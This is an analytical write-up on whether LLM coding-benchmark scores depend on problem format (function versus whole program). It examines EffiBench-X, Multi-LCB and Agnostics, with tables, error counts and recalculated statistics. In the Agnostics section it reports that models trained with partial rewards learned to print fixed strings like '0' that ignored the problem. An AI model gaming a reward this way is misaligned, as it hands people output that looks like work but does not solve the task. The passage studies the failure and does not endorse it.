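The first bracket is the score difference between the two sets of problems in the same format. The second is the effect of format on the same problems. Qing and colleagues measured F_L and S_C, but nobody measured F_C, the score on the contest problems rewritten as functions. Format would account for about 7 of the 28 points if DeepSeek-R1 scored 65% on those rewritten problems, and for none if it scored 57.60%.

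The paper has no difficulty labels, but it does report results by website:

| Model | LeetCode (functional) | CodeChef | Codeforces | AtCoder | Aizu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.60% | 76.88% | 56.67% | 48.21% | 45.96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.74% | 72.94% | 56.67% | 48.77% | 38.89% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.48% | 79.21% | 58.33% | 49.78% | 36.36% |
| GPT-4o | 45.02% | 52.15% | 30.00% | 39.93% | 25.76% |
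| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 92.50% | 64.52% | 61.67% | 63.42% | 65.15% |

All the columns except LeetCode are stdio. DeepSeek-R1's scores on the stdio columns span 31 points, which is more than the gap between its function and stdio scores. That gap would be 9 points if all the stdio problems came from CodeChef and 37 if they all came from AtCoder. Averaged over the 26 models, LeetCode scores are less than 5 points higher than CodeChef scores and 20 points higher than AtCoder scores. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, score higher on CodeChef than on LeetCode, even though their CodeChef solutions also have to read the input.

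The 16-point average gap depends heavily on which contest sites Qing and colleagues drew on. This shows that, for most models, having to write a whole program is not enough by itself to produce a large drop. It doesn't prove that difficulty is the cause, since the sites may also differ in how complicated their input layouts are.

Gemini-2.5-Pro doesn't fit this account. It scores between 61% and 66% on all four stdio sites, even though other models' scores vary widely across those sites, and then 92.50% on LeetCode. It trails Gemini-2.5-Flash by 15 points on CodeChef but leads it by 16 on LeetCode. Harder problems should not reverse the order of two models, but something about how Gemini-2.5-Pro writes complete programs might. These results are the best sign in the paper of a real format effect, but they concern one model, and nobody has published an analysis of the failed programs.

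Other evidence suggests that difficulty could easily produce gaps of this size. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems from Codeforces and olympiad-level contests. It excludes LeetCode problems because they are easier and especially likely to appear in training data. DeepSeek-R1 solved 56.3% of the easy problems, 9.9% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its score fell 46 points from easy to medium without any switch from functions to whole programs.

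*Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower score for the same model. It solved 5 of 80 problems, or about 6%, from regional university contests held in 2024, in a set that excluded the hardest problems. DeepSeek-R1's score on contest problems can therefore range from 6% to 77%, depending on the collection.

Some models may have seen the problems during training, which could add to the score gap. Qing and colleagues favoured problems released after October 2023, a common training cutoff for models at the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro appeared in 2025 and could have trained on later material. A search of public text collections flagged at most 11 of the 623 problems, but the paper does not give the count for each website. If the training data included more solutions from LeetCode than from the other websites,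 the functional scores would be too high for a reason unrelated to format.

The two groups of problems also differ in how their tests were checked. Language models wrote the programs that generate the test inputs. For functional problems, Qing and colleagues ran a known solution through the template in all six languages and repaired templates that failed. For stdio problems, they required a solution in only one language. A blank line or stray space that a C++ solution tolerates could therefore remain in a stdio test and crash correct Java programs. There is no evidence that this happened often, but *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) found defects in tests written by GPT-3.5 Turbo for 122 of the 1,000 problems in EffiBench, an earlier Python-only benchmark built from LeetCode. Those were functional problems, so faulty tests can lower scores on either type.

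### How often programs misread their input

Studies that classify errors test the parsing explanation more directly. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written them in C++, Java, C and Rust for 1,651 contest-style problems. One of the categories, "incorrect input processing", covers errors caused by wrong assumptions about the input format. Its share differs greatly between languages:

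| Language | Share given in the text | Count | All runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 26.0% | 1,045 | 4,051 |
| Rust | 22.4% | 1,264 | 5,700 |
| C++ | 4.3% | 69 | 1,616 |
| C | 1.3% | 36 | 2,955 |

These are percentages of the runtime errors in each language under the basic prompt, not of all programs or all failures, because the study leaves out programs that printed a wrong answer or ran out of time. The counts give slightly lower shares for three of the languages, such as 25.8% for Java.

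This omission also explains much of the difference between languages. C and C++ programs usually read input with `scanf` or `cin`, which skip spaces and line breaks. If the code was written for a different input layout, the program often keeps running with the wrong values and prints a wrong answer. Java and Rust programs tend to read line by line and parse strictly, so the same mistake stops the program with an error. The low figures for C and C++ therefore don't mean that models understand the input better in those languages.

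The Java figure of 1,045 is only 1.8% of the roughly 57,800 programs that seven models would produce per language by writing five for each of 1,651 problems. For Rust the share is 2.2%. The true rates of misread input are higher, since some misreadings lead to wrong answers rather than crashes, even in Java and Rust. The automatic classifier also missed 9 of the 28 Rust programs with this error in a sample that two experts labelled by hand. Even so, misread input would have to be far more common than these crashes to explain a gap of 16 points, let alone 28.

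Three models appear in both this study and EffiBench-X, which allows a rough check of whether misread input caused the format gap. If it did, the models that misread input most should have the widest gaps.

| Model | Java programs that crashed on input | Format gap in EffiBench-X |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.6% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1.8% | 12.3 points |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.9% | 17.5 points |

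The model that crashes most on input actually loses the least. This is partly because a weak model has fewer points to lose, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solves only 29% of the functional problems. But measured as a fraction of the functional score, the losses are 24%, 30% and 31%, and the model that crashes most still loses the least. A comparison of three models on two different sets of problems can't settle whether parsing explains the gap, but it doesn't support that explanation.

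Input mistakes also matter less as problems get harder. Nogueira and colleagues found that these mistakes fell from 25.8% of runtime errors on the easiest problems to 10.9% on the hardest. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1's failures on university contests, where the most common general errors were in solution design (28.6%) and the handling of boundary cases (15.5%). They listed input and output errors last.

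Formatting errors look more important in a study of the tasks that defeat every model. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models on 865 tasks and inspected the 114 that none of them solved. They recorded a formatting mistake when the algorithm was right but the solution broke a strict input or output requirement:

| Benchmark | Tasks that all six models failed | With formatting mistakes |
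|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1 | 0 |
| MBPP | 2 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35 | 10 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 76 | 32 |

A task can show several kinds of mistake because six models each wrote a different program for it. Of the 35 LiveCodeBench tasks, 31 also involved a flawed or incomplete algorithm, so correcting the format might not have fixed all ten.

Most of these formatting mistakes occurred in the functional format. BigCodeBench, where models write functions that use software libraries, accounts for 32 of the 42. Sharifloo and colleagues describe a LiveCodeBench task that required a return value of `"23"`, with the quotation marks, but the models returned only the digits. Sharifloo and colleagues also found BigCodeBench-Hard tasks whose tests required details that the prompt didn't specify. Because function problems also produce formatting failures, moving a problem to stdio could have a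 smaller net effect than the number of parsing errors suggests.

### Using the gap as an estimate

The published gap accurately describes how these models performed on this collection. Because of the gap, a model's overall score also depends on the mix of problems. DeepSeek-R1's Pass@1 of 72.79% is the average of its two scores, weighted by 338 functional and 285 stdio problems, and a benchmark with a larger share of LeetCode problems would have given it a higher score. Comparing overall scores from two benchmarks therefore requires knowing the mix of problems in each.

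The gap partly reflects differences between the functional and stdio problems, whereas conversion keeps the problems the same, so only the second bracket of the equation matters for estimating its effect. The data therefore don't support using the gap to predict that converting the functional 43% of LiveCodeBench version 5 to stdio would lower DeepSeek-R1's overall score by 12 points. The results by website and the error counts both suggest a much smaller effect for most models, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as a possible exception. Measuring the effect requires the same problems in both formats. Multi-LCB comes closer to this by comparing results on converted problems with published scores for the originals.

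## Multi-LCB: converted problems compared with published scores

Multi-LCB tests models on all 1,055 problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench, in twelve programming languages. Ivanova and colleagues built it to find out whether models that write good Python also write good C++, Java or Rust. They converted LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems to stdio, then compared the Python scores they measured with published LiveCodeBench scores for the same models. They concluded that the conversion had not made the problems harder.

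Both sides of this comparison use the same problems, but other people produced the published scores, often with different settings, so the two sides still differ in more than format.

### How the conversion works

Problems from AtCoder and Codeforces keep their original tests. For LeetCode problems, an automatic pipeline rewrites both the examples in the problem statement and all the tests, including the hidden ones. It writes a list as values separated by spaces. For a two-dimensional array it first gives the number of rows, then puts each row on its own line, so `[[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]` becomes:

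```text
2
1 2 3
4 5 6
```

The row count removes several of the ambiguities in CURE's rule. Rows of different lengths stay distinct, the program can detect where the array ends, and `[]` now starts with 0 while `[[]]` starts with 1. A list of strings is still ambiguous if a string contains a space.

The prompt also gives the model more help than CURE's did. It keeps the original statement and adds a converted example. In one problem, the original example reads `enemyEnergies = [3, 2, 2], currentEnergy = 2`, and the prompt that Ivanova and colleagues print then shows the same input as a program will receive it:

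```text
3 2 2
2
```

A model can match each variable to its line. The prompt also explains the row count for two-dimensional arrays.

Lists still have no length line, which matters more in some languages than in others. Python's `input()` reads exactly one line, so it stops at the end of the list. But a C++ program that uses `cin >>` to read numbers until the input runs out would read the 2 on the second line as a fourth enemy. To avoid this, it has to read line by line, which C++ contest programs seldom need to do.

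Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 tasks by hand and found no inconsistencies caused by language-specific features. This supports their view that the problems make sense outside Python. They do not report running known correct solutions on the converted tests, which would have shown whether the converter had damaged any inputs or answers.

Multi-LCB's results limit how many problems can have broken tests. The main comparison covers problems from February to May 2025, and its ten-attempt scores are consistent with a set of 131 problems. Given ten attempts per problem, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 solved 118 of them (90.1%) in its best language. All twelve languages share the same tests, so at most 13 problems can have tests that no program passes. The true number is probably much lower, because some of the 13 are simply hard.

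### The seventeen comparisons

The fidelity check covers three periods of LiveCodeBench. The differences below are the Multi-LCB score minus the published score, in percentage points:

| Period | Model | Published | Multi-LCB | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–May 2025 (v6) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 74.1% | 74.0% | −0.1 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 68.7% | 66.3% | −2.4 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 66.0% | 64.0% | −2.0 |
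| | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.6% | 64.4% | −1.2 |
| | OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B | 61.4% | 56.0% | −5.4 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.4% | 55.0% | −2.4 |
| | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 55.7% | 58.9% | +3.2 |
| | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 51.8% | 43.8% | −8.0 |
| Oct 2024–Feb 2025 (v5) | Qwen3-32B | 65.7% | 64.3% | −1.4 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 63.5% | 56.7% | −6.8 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.6% | 61.0% | −1.6 |
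| | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 49.1% | −8.4 |
| | Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 24.7% | 19.8% | −4.9 |
| Aug 2024–Feb 2025 (v4–v5) | OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B | 69.9% | 65.3% | −4.6 |
| | OlympicCoder-32B | 54.5% | 52.3% | −2.2 |
| | OlympicCoder-7B | 40.7% | 35.6% | −5.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 28.3% | 27.6% | −0.7 |

The paper prints −8.6 for Qwen3-8B, but its two scores differ by 8.4.

Ivanova and colleagues summarise the table as a mean absolute deviation of "only about 3%". Recalculating from the table gives 3.6 points. More importantly, an absolute deviation ignores direction, and 16 of the 17 differences are negative. The signed mean is −3.2 points, almost as large in magnitude as the absolute mean. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the differences to "natural leaderboard variance", but random variation should raise scores about as often as it lowers them.

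They also state that the ranking of the models "remains consistent", and it mostly does. Of the 44 pairs of models that can be compared within the three periods, 40 keep their order. The biggest change is in the version 6 period, where Qwen3-235B-A22B moves from seventh to fifth of eight models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B also swap third and fourth place in that period, and Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B swap second and third in the version 5 period.

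Shifts of this size can matter when models have similar scores. In September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's results for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark by Jain and colleagues, were within about one point of each other. Claude Fable 5.1 was first at 90.52%. Vals AI is an evaluation company.

### How much is random variation

For the version 6 period, Ivanova and colleagues ran each model ten times and reported the average score with a ± figure. They don't define this figure, but it is presumably the standard deviation, a measure of how far single runs typically are from the average. Five of the eight differences are smaller than the model's ± figure. DeepSeek-R1-0528's fall of 2.4 points is slightly larger than its ±2.0, and Qwen3-235B-A22B's rise of 3.2 is slightly larger than its ±2.8. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507's fall of 8.0 points is far larger than its ±2.8.

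An average of ten runs has about a third of the error of a single run, so DeepSeek-R1-0528's 2.4-point difference would be nearly four times the error in its Multi-LCB score. But the published score has an error too, and the table does not give the number of runs behind it. If each published score came from one run with the same spread, the average difference for these eight models would have a standard error of about 2 points, and their average of −2.3 would be weak evidence of a shift.

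The direction of the differences is stronger evidence. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 16 of 17 would be negative only about once in 7,300 tries. That calculation requires 17 independent comparisons, though, and these are not independent:

- Two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B, appear twice, so there are only 15 different models. Eight of the 15 belong to the Qwen3 family.
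- The October-to-February period lies inside the August-to-February period, so those nine rows share many problems.
- All eight models in the version 6 period answered the same 131 problems. One damaged test could lower all their scores together, by up to 0.8 points each.
- The same prompts, software and time limits apply to every row. A single unfavourable setting could make nearly all the differences negative.

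The table is therefore good evidence that Multi-LCB's Python scores tend to be a little lower than published ones, but much weaker evidence about why.

### A small fall in the total can hide a larger one

If conversion caused the whole fall, the fall among the converted problems must be larger than the fall in the total. Let Δ be the change in the total score, s the share of problems that were converted, c the effect of conversion on those problems, and g any change that affects all problems equally. Then

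$$\Delta = g + s\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{\Delta - g}{s}$$

LeetCode problems make up 43% of version 5 as a whole, but the share varies over time and may be different in the three periods. With g set to zero, a range of shares gives these effects:

| Share converted | Average fall of 3.2 points (all 17 rows) | Fall of 2.3 points (version 6 average) | Fall of 8.0 points (Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507) |
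|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 points | 8 points | 27 points |
| 43% | 7 points | 5 points | 19 points |
| 50% | 6 points | 5 points | 16 points |

So a difference of "about 3%" in the total could reflect a 7-point loss on the converted problems, which would be hard to describe as no added difficulty. These figures would be the loss only if nothing else had changed, so they are not estimates of the actual loss.

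If other settings lowered scores by 1 point on every problem, the estimated effect of conversion at a 43% share would shrink from 7.4 points to 5.1. If they lowered scores by 3.2 points, it would be zero. If they lowered scores by 4 points, conversion would have raised the scores on converted problems by almost 2 points, which could happen if the added examples made some problems clearer. The estimate therefore depends mostly on g.

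### Temperature explains part of the gap

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The Multi-LCB scores in the fidelity check come from runs at 0.2, which is low. Ivanova and colleagues also ran the version 6 problems at 0.6 and 1.0, but did not compare those results with the published scores. Doing so for 0.6 changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Difference at 0.2 | Difference at 0.6 |
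|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | −8.0 | −6.9 |
| **Average** | **−2.3** | **−1.0** |

The converted problems were the same at both temperatures, so conversion alone cannot explain the 1.3 points that disappeared. Without Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the average difference for the remaining seven models is −0.1 at temperature 0.6. At 1.0, however, the average difference is −1.6, largely because DeepSeek-R1-0528 falls to 59.8%, so the result does not improve steadily with temperature.

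Temperature may also explain part of the largest falls in the version 5 period. Ivanova and colleagues did not publish scores at 0.6 for that period, but in the version 6 period, increasing the temperature from 0.2 to 0.6 raised Qwen3-8B's score by 4.2 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.4. Their version 5 falls were 8.4 and 6.8 points. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose version 5 falls were below 2 points, gained only 1.0 and 0.3. If the version 6 gains carry over to version 5, temperature would explain half of Qwen3-8B's fall and about a third of Qwen3-14B's.

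One likely reason is that reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves when their sampling is not random enough. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports such loops in the small model Qwen3.5-4B when it always chose the most likely next word, and uses a temperature of 0.6 for its reasoning runs instead.

### Other possible causes

LiveCodeBench evaluations normally use one prompt for problems with starter code and another for problems without it, as in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026). Multi-LCB gives every problem nearly the same stdio instructions, so its LeetCode problems lose their starter code and get a different prompt as well as different tests. Evaluators also change prompts for other reasons. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes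 its changes to the benchmarks' default prompts as slight, but its prompt asks the model to explain its thinking and give a plan before the code.

Evaluators cap how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may write. Ivanova and colleagues set the cap separately for each model according to its configuration, and published scores may come from runs with higher caps. A cap can cut off many of a reasoning model's answers. When *Breaking the Space Barrier* gave Qwen3.5-4B up to 16,384 tokens on 20 LiveCodeBench problems, 15 answers hit the limit, and all 5 that finished passed. Ivanova and colleagues also set the software to stop at the three backticks that close a code block. If that rule applied during a model's reasoning, a code sketch could have ended the reply early.

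Multi-LCB limits each test to six seconds and caps memory at 4 GB. More programs would fail if its machine were slower or its limits stricter than those used for the published scores. Ivanova and colleagues found that timeouts were more common among reasoning models, which make up most of the fidelity table.

Nine of the published scores come from Hugging Face pages, four from the Qwen3 technical report and four from LiveCodeBench's own leaderboard. Multi-LCB's scores average 1.5 points below the leaderboard's and 3.7 points below the others. The effect of conversion should not depend on who published the original score, so the larger gap may arise because model developers can choose settings that suit their models. The comparison is fragile, because one Multi-LCB score is higher than the leaderboard's, and without it the average would be 3.0 points below the leaderboard's.

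Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model with the positive difference, can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. Its 58.9% is the score with reasoning, but the published 55.7% may come from a different mode, because the fidelity table marks the other Qwen3 models of this kind as using reasoning and leaves this one unmarked.

None of these causes clearly explains why Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 loses 8.0 points, or 6.9 at the higher temperature. The thinking version loses only 0.1. Widespread damage to the tests is an unlikely explanation, because tests that no correct program could pass would have hurt both versions. Perhaps the version without long reasoning mishandles the converted input more often, or the developer's settings helped it more. Counting its input errors on converted problems would help decide between these two explanations.

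### AtCoder problems as a control

The unconverted problems offer a way to separate conversion from most of the other causes. Temperature, token limits and time limits apply to AtCoder problems too, but conversion does not. Subtracting the change on AtCoder from the change on LeetCode gives a rough estimate of the effect of conversion:

$$\text{effect} \approx (\text{LeetCode}_{\text{Multi-LCB}} - \text{LeetCode}_{\text{published}}) - (\text{AtCoder}_{\text{Multi-LCB}} - \text{AtCoder}_{\text{published}})$$

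If a model lost 3 points on both groups, conversion would probably have no effect. If it lost 7 on LeetCode and none on AtCoder, conversion would be the most likely cause. This estimate of conversion's effect would include the effect of losing the starter code, and it would be wrong if the other settings affected the two groups differently. For example, token limits should lower scores most on problems that need long reasoning.

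Ivanova and colleagues report Multi-LCB scores separately for LeetCode and AtCoder, for each model and language, and note that some models do better on one site and some on the other. This split works well for the newest problems because all 175 added in version 6 come from these two sites, according to *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026). But the fidelity table gives only totals for the published scores, so it lacks the separate figures needed to compare them with the Multi-LCB scores for each site.

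The Multi-LCB scores by website are not enough to determine whether format conversion changes a model's score, because the sites' problems also differ in difficulty, as they do in EffiBench-X. Running the same model on each LeetCode problem in its original and converted formats would control for difficulty.

### The claim and the paper's own limitations

Ivanova and colleagues conclude from the fidelity table that their conversion introduces "no artificial difficulty for Python tasks". Their limitations section is more cautious and closer to what the evidence supports. In it, they acknowledge the risk of parsing and formatting failures and that conversion "may alter task complexity differently across programming languages". The table makes a large loss in Python unlikely for most of the models, particularly at a temperature of 0.6, but it doesn't rule out an average effect of a few points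 on the converted problems.

The second limitation matters more for the paper's main findings, which concern differences between languages. The fidelity check covers only Python, where reading a line of numbers takes one short statement. In the error analysis, crashes were far more common in Java, C# and Go than in Python, and Ivanova and colleagues link this to input handling. Wrong answers were still the most common cause of failure for every model. Strong models also seem to handle the layout in C++, where Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 scored 75.8%, against 74.0% in Python.

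On the full benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solves 38.7% of the problems in TypeScript but only 5.7% in JavaScript. Programming ability is hard to credit for this gap, because TypeScript is JavaScript with added type declarations, so a model that knows an algorithm in one can nearly always write it in the other. Ivanova and colleagues ran JavaScript in Node.js and TypeScript in Deno, which read standard input differently. The model may have used a way of reading input that failed in Node.js, although the paper does not investigate the gap.

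Conversion is unlikely to be the cause here. Roughly half of the problems were originally in stdio format, so a model that failed only the converted ones would probably have scored well above 5.7%. Leaving out every functional problem would remove the risk from conversion, but scores could still depend on how each language reads its input.

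## Agnostics: rewriting problems with a language model, or leaving them out

CURE and Multi-LCB convert function problems with a fixed rule. Agnostics, by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, instead uses a language model to rewrite each MBPP problem and drops every functional problem from LiveCodeBench.

Agnostics is a method for training models to program in languages that are scarce in their training data. The experiments cover Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. For each training problem, the model writes 32 programs in the chosen language. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The problems come from three datasets, and the X in their names stands for the programming language:

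| Dataset | Preparation | Problems | Use in the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ag-MBPP-X | A language model rewrote each problem | 776 of MBPP's 974 | Training |
| Ag-Codeforces-X | Only problems with one right output per input | 5,369, plus 105 held out | Training |
| Ag-LiveCodeBench-X | Only problems already in stdio format | 499 of LiveCodeBench's 880 | Testing |

Agnostics uses the rewritten problems only for training, so a bad rewrite can change a score only by changing what the model learns. In CURE or Multi-LCB, by contrast, a bad conversion could make a test problem impossible to pass.

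### How the model rewrites a problem

Qwen3-32B received an MBPP description with its assertions and had to return a new description, an input format, an output format and the tests as text. The prompt required values to be separated with spaces and line breaks, each row of a two-dimensional list to be on its own line, two such lists to be separated with two line breaks, and decimal numbers to be rounded to four places.

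The problem now includes the input format, so the solver doesn't have to guess the layout as it did in CURE. A few different inputs still produce the same text. For example, the arguments `[[1], []], [[2]]` and `[[1]], [[], [2]]` both become a 1, two blank lines and a 2. Rounding also doesn't determine how to print a whole number. Lua 5.1 prints the result of 4/2 as `2`, Julia prints `2.0`, and a program that always shows four decimal places prints `2.0000`. Unless the output format specifies the trailing zeros or the comparator ignores them, the same algorithm could pass in one language and fail in another.

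Qwen3-32B also produced the expected outputs, copying each one from an assertion and doing any rounding itself. A mistake there would make a test reject correct programs. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues do not describe running known solutions on the rewritten tests, although every MBPP problem comes with one. They do describe checking for overlap with Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, and they found none. That check protects the benchmark scores from leaked problems, but it can't detect a wrong expected output.

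Agnostics also doesn't explain why 198 problems, a fifth of MBPP, are missing from the dataset. If the language model failed mostly on problems with awkward arguments, the remaining problems are simpler than MBPP as a whole.

### What a rewrite can change

The rewrite of the non-prime exercise makes a small change, adding that the number is at least 2. The one-line function given earlier returns `False` for 1, which is wrong under the original description because 1 is not a prime number. The added condition narrows the task by excluding 1 as an input, so this error no longer matters. Neither of the two tests shown with the exercise uses 1, so the same programs pass them in both versions.

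Other tasks leave the rewriter more to decide. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, print an MBPP task that asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array. Its first assertion is:

```python
assert smallest_missing([0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], 0, 6) == 7
```

The description doesn't mention the 0 and the 6. In all three assertions, these two numbers match the positions of the first and last elements, so they probably mark the part of the array to search. A rewriter that explains this gives the solver information it originally had to infer. If the rewriter leaves the numbers out, the task becomes easier and the expected answers still hold. If it describes them as the range of values to consider, the problem contradicts its own test, because the expected answer, 7, is outside that range.

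In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues say that one of MBPP's main problems is its reliance on test cases to convey the right signature. Their adaptation has clearer descriptions and grades each program on several sets of assertions. Clearer descriptions can make a large difference. Hand edits by Austin and colleagues, which included fixes to ambiguous descriptions, coincided with a 16-point rise. If a rewrite clarified the descriptions in a test set, it would raise pass@1, and an evaluator might wrongly credit the stdio format for the gain.

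### What a bad rewrite does in training

Agnostics compares each program with the others written for the same problem. If program i earns reward R_i, its weight in the update is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 32 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each passing program gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failing one about −0.4. Training makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If a faulty test makes the problem impossible, all 32 programs get the same reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, which wastes computing time but does little harm.

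A rewrite that some wrong programs satisfy is worse, because training then reinforces the mistake. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw how readily models learn whatever the grader rewards. In one experiment, they gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The models began to submit "draft" answers that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out Codeforces problems, the two models trained this way scored 13% and 16%, against 25% for the model trained without partial rewards. A few bad rewrites among 776 would have a much weaker effect in the same direction.

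### Leaving problems out

Leaving problems out of LiveCodeBench avoids all of this. The 499 remaining problems keep their original statements and tests. Comparisons within the benchmark are sound because the tests are the same for every language. For example, Qwen3-4B solves 34% of the problems in Python and 11% in Lua, and conversion can't have caused any of that gap.

The cost is that the score no longer describes LiveCodeBench. All the LeetCode problems are gone, leaving those from AtCoder and Codeforces. If L is a model's score on the 381 excluded problems and K its score on the 499 kept ones, the full benchmark score is

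$$0.433\,L + 0.567\,K$$

A model that solves 60% of the excluded problems and 40% of the others would score 48.7% on the full set and 40% on the reduced one. The difference is always 0.433 × (L − K), where L is the model's solve rate on the excluded problems and K is its rate on the others. Excluding problems can also change how models rank. In EffiBench-X, GPT-4o trailed Claude-3.5-Haiku on LeetCode problems but led it on problems from the other sites.

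The source problems for Ag-Codeforces-X were already in stdio format, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues removed those with several valid outputs and those that require a program to interact with the judge. They also dropped the original time and memory limits, so a slow algorithm can earn the reward if it finishes within the grader's own limit. A model trained on these problems therefore gets less practice at writing fast code than it would under the contest's limits.

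### Lua and R move in opposite directions

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested their models on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X and on MultiPL-E, the translated version of HumanEval. After training on the rewritten MBPP, Qwen3-4B's pass@1 changed as follows:

| Language | Ag-LiveCodeBench-X (stdio) | MultiPL-E (functional) |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% → 15% | 61% → 51% |
| Julia | 10% → 15% | 51% → 62% |
| R | 10% → 9% | 36% → 41% |

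The training appears to help in Lua but not in R when measured on the stdio benchmark, and in R but not in Lua when measured on the functional benchmark.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Three models trained on Codeforces problems in Lua, with the same group size and temperature, scored 19.9%, 21.6% and 23.0% on the stdio benchmark. If training on MBPP varies as much, the one-point fall in R is too small to distinguish from chance, while the four-point rise in Lua is probably real. There are no repeated runs for MultiPL-E, but a fall of 10 points is about 16 problems, which is unlikely to be chance alone.

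Neither format nor difficulty alone explains the results for all three languages. A format effect could explain why the Lua model got worse at writing functions after practising whole programs, but the R and Julia models had the same practice and gained more on functions than on whole programs. Difficulty could explain the Julia and R results, because MBPP exercises are easy and training on them might help most on an easy benchmark like HumanEval. However, the Lua model improved on contest problems and declined on short exercises.

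The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the benchmarks differ in both respects at once:

| | Functional | Stdio |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises | MultiPL-E | No published scores |
| Contest-style problems | No published scores | Ag-LiveCodeBench-X |

Existing problems could fill both gaps. According to nuprl, the Hugging Face account that hosts the datasets, Ag-MBPP-X has a test split, which would provide short exercises in stdio format. The 381 excluded LeetCode problems, with their tests translated into Lua, Julia and R, would provide harder problems in functional format. If the Lua model did well on the rewritten exercises and badly on the LeetCode functions, format would be the likely cause of its decline.

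### Training on contest problems carries over to functions

The models trained on Codeforces are strong evidence against a general conflict between the two formats. They too practised only on stdio problems, and all 15 combinations of model and language improved on MultiPL-E:

| Model | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% → 64% | 51% → 54% | 36% → 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 44% → 52% |
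| SmolLM3-3B | 11% → 14% | 12% → 14% | 18% → 21% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40% → 41% | 39% → 43% | 34% → 35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 40% → 42% | 54% → 55% | 37% → 52% |

Several of these gains are small enough to be noise on their own, but noise would not make all 15 positive. The average gain is 4.4 points, compared with 6.9 on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X.

Training on whole programs doesn't by itself explain why the MBPP-trained Lua model fell 10 points, since the same base model gained 3 points in Lua after Codeforces training. Faulty rewrites are not a convincing cause either, because the Julia and R models learned from the same 776 problems and improved on MultiPL-E. But the MBPP set is much smaller than the Codeforces set, and its prompts may have been more uniform. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues varied the layout of the Codeforces prompts and left the example input out of some, which they found helped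 the training carry over to other benchmarks. They don't describe doing this for MBPP. The Lua model might have picked up a habit such as printing an answer that the function should return. Reading its failed MultiPL-E programs would show whether it did, but the published error analysis covers only the stdio benchmark.

After Codeforces training in Lua, Qwen3-4B's Lua score on the stdio benchmark rose from 11% to 23%, but its Python score on the same problems went from 34% to 33%. Working out an input layout from a problem statement is much the same task in both languages, so the Python score should also have risen if the model had become better at it. Most of the gain must therefore come from better Lua, which includes knowing Lua's commands for reading input.

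An analysis of OCaml programs supports this. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the bugs in five programs for each of 100 problems. After training, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. These mistakes would break a single function or a whole program, so fixing them should help in either format.

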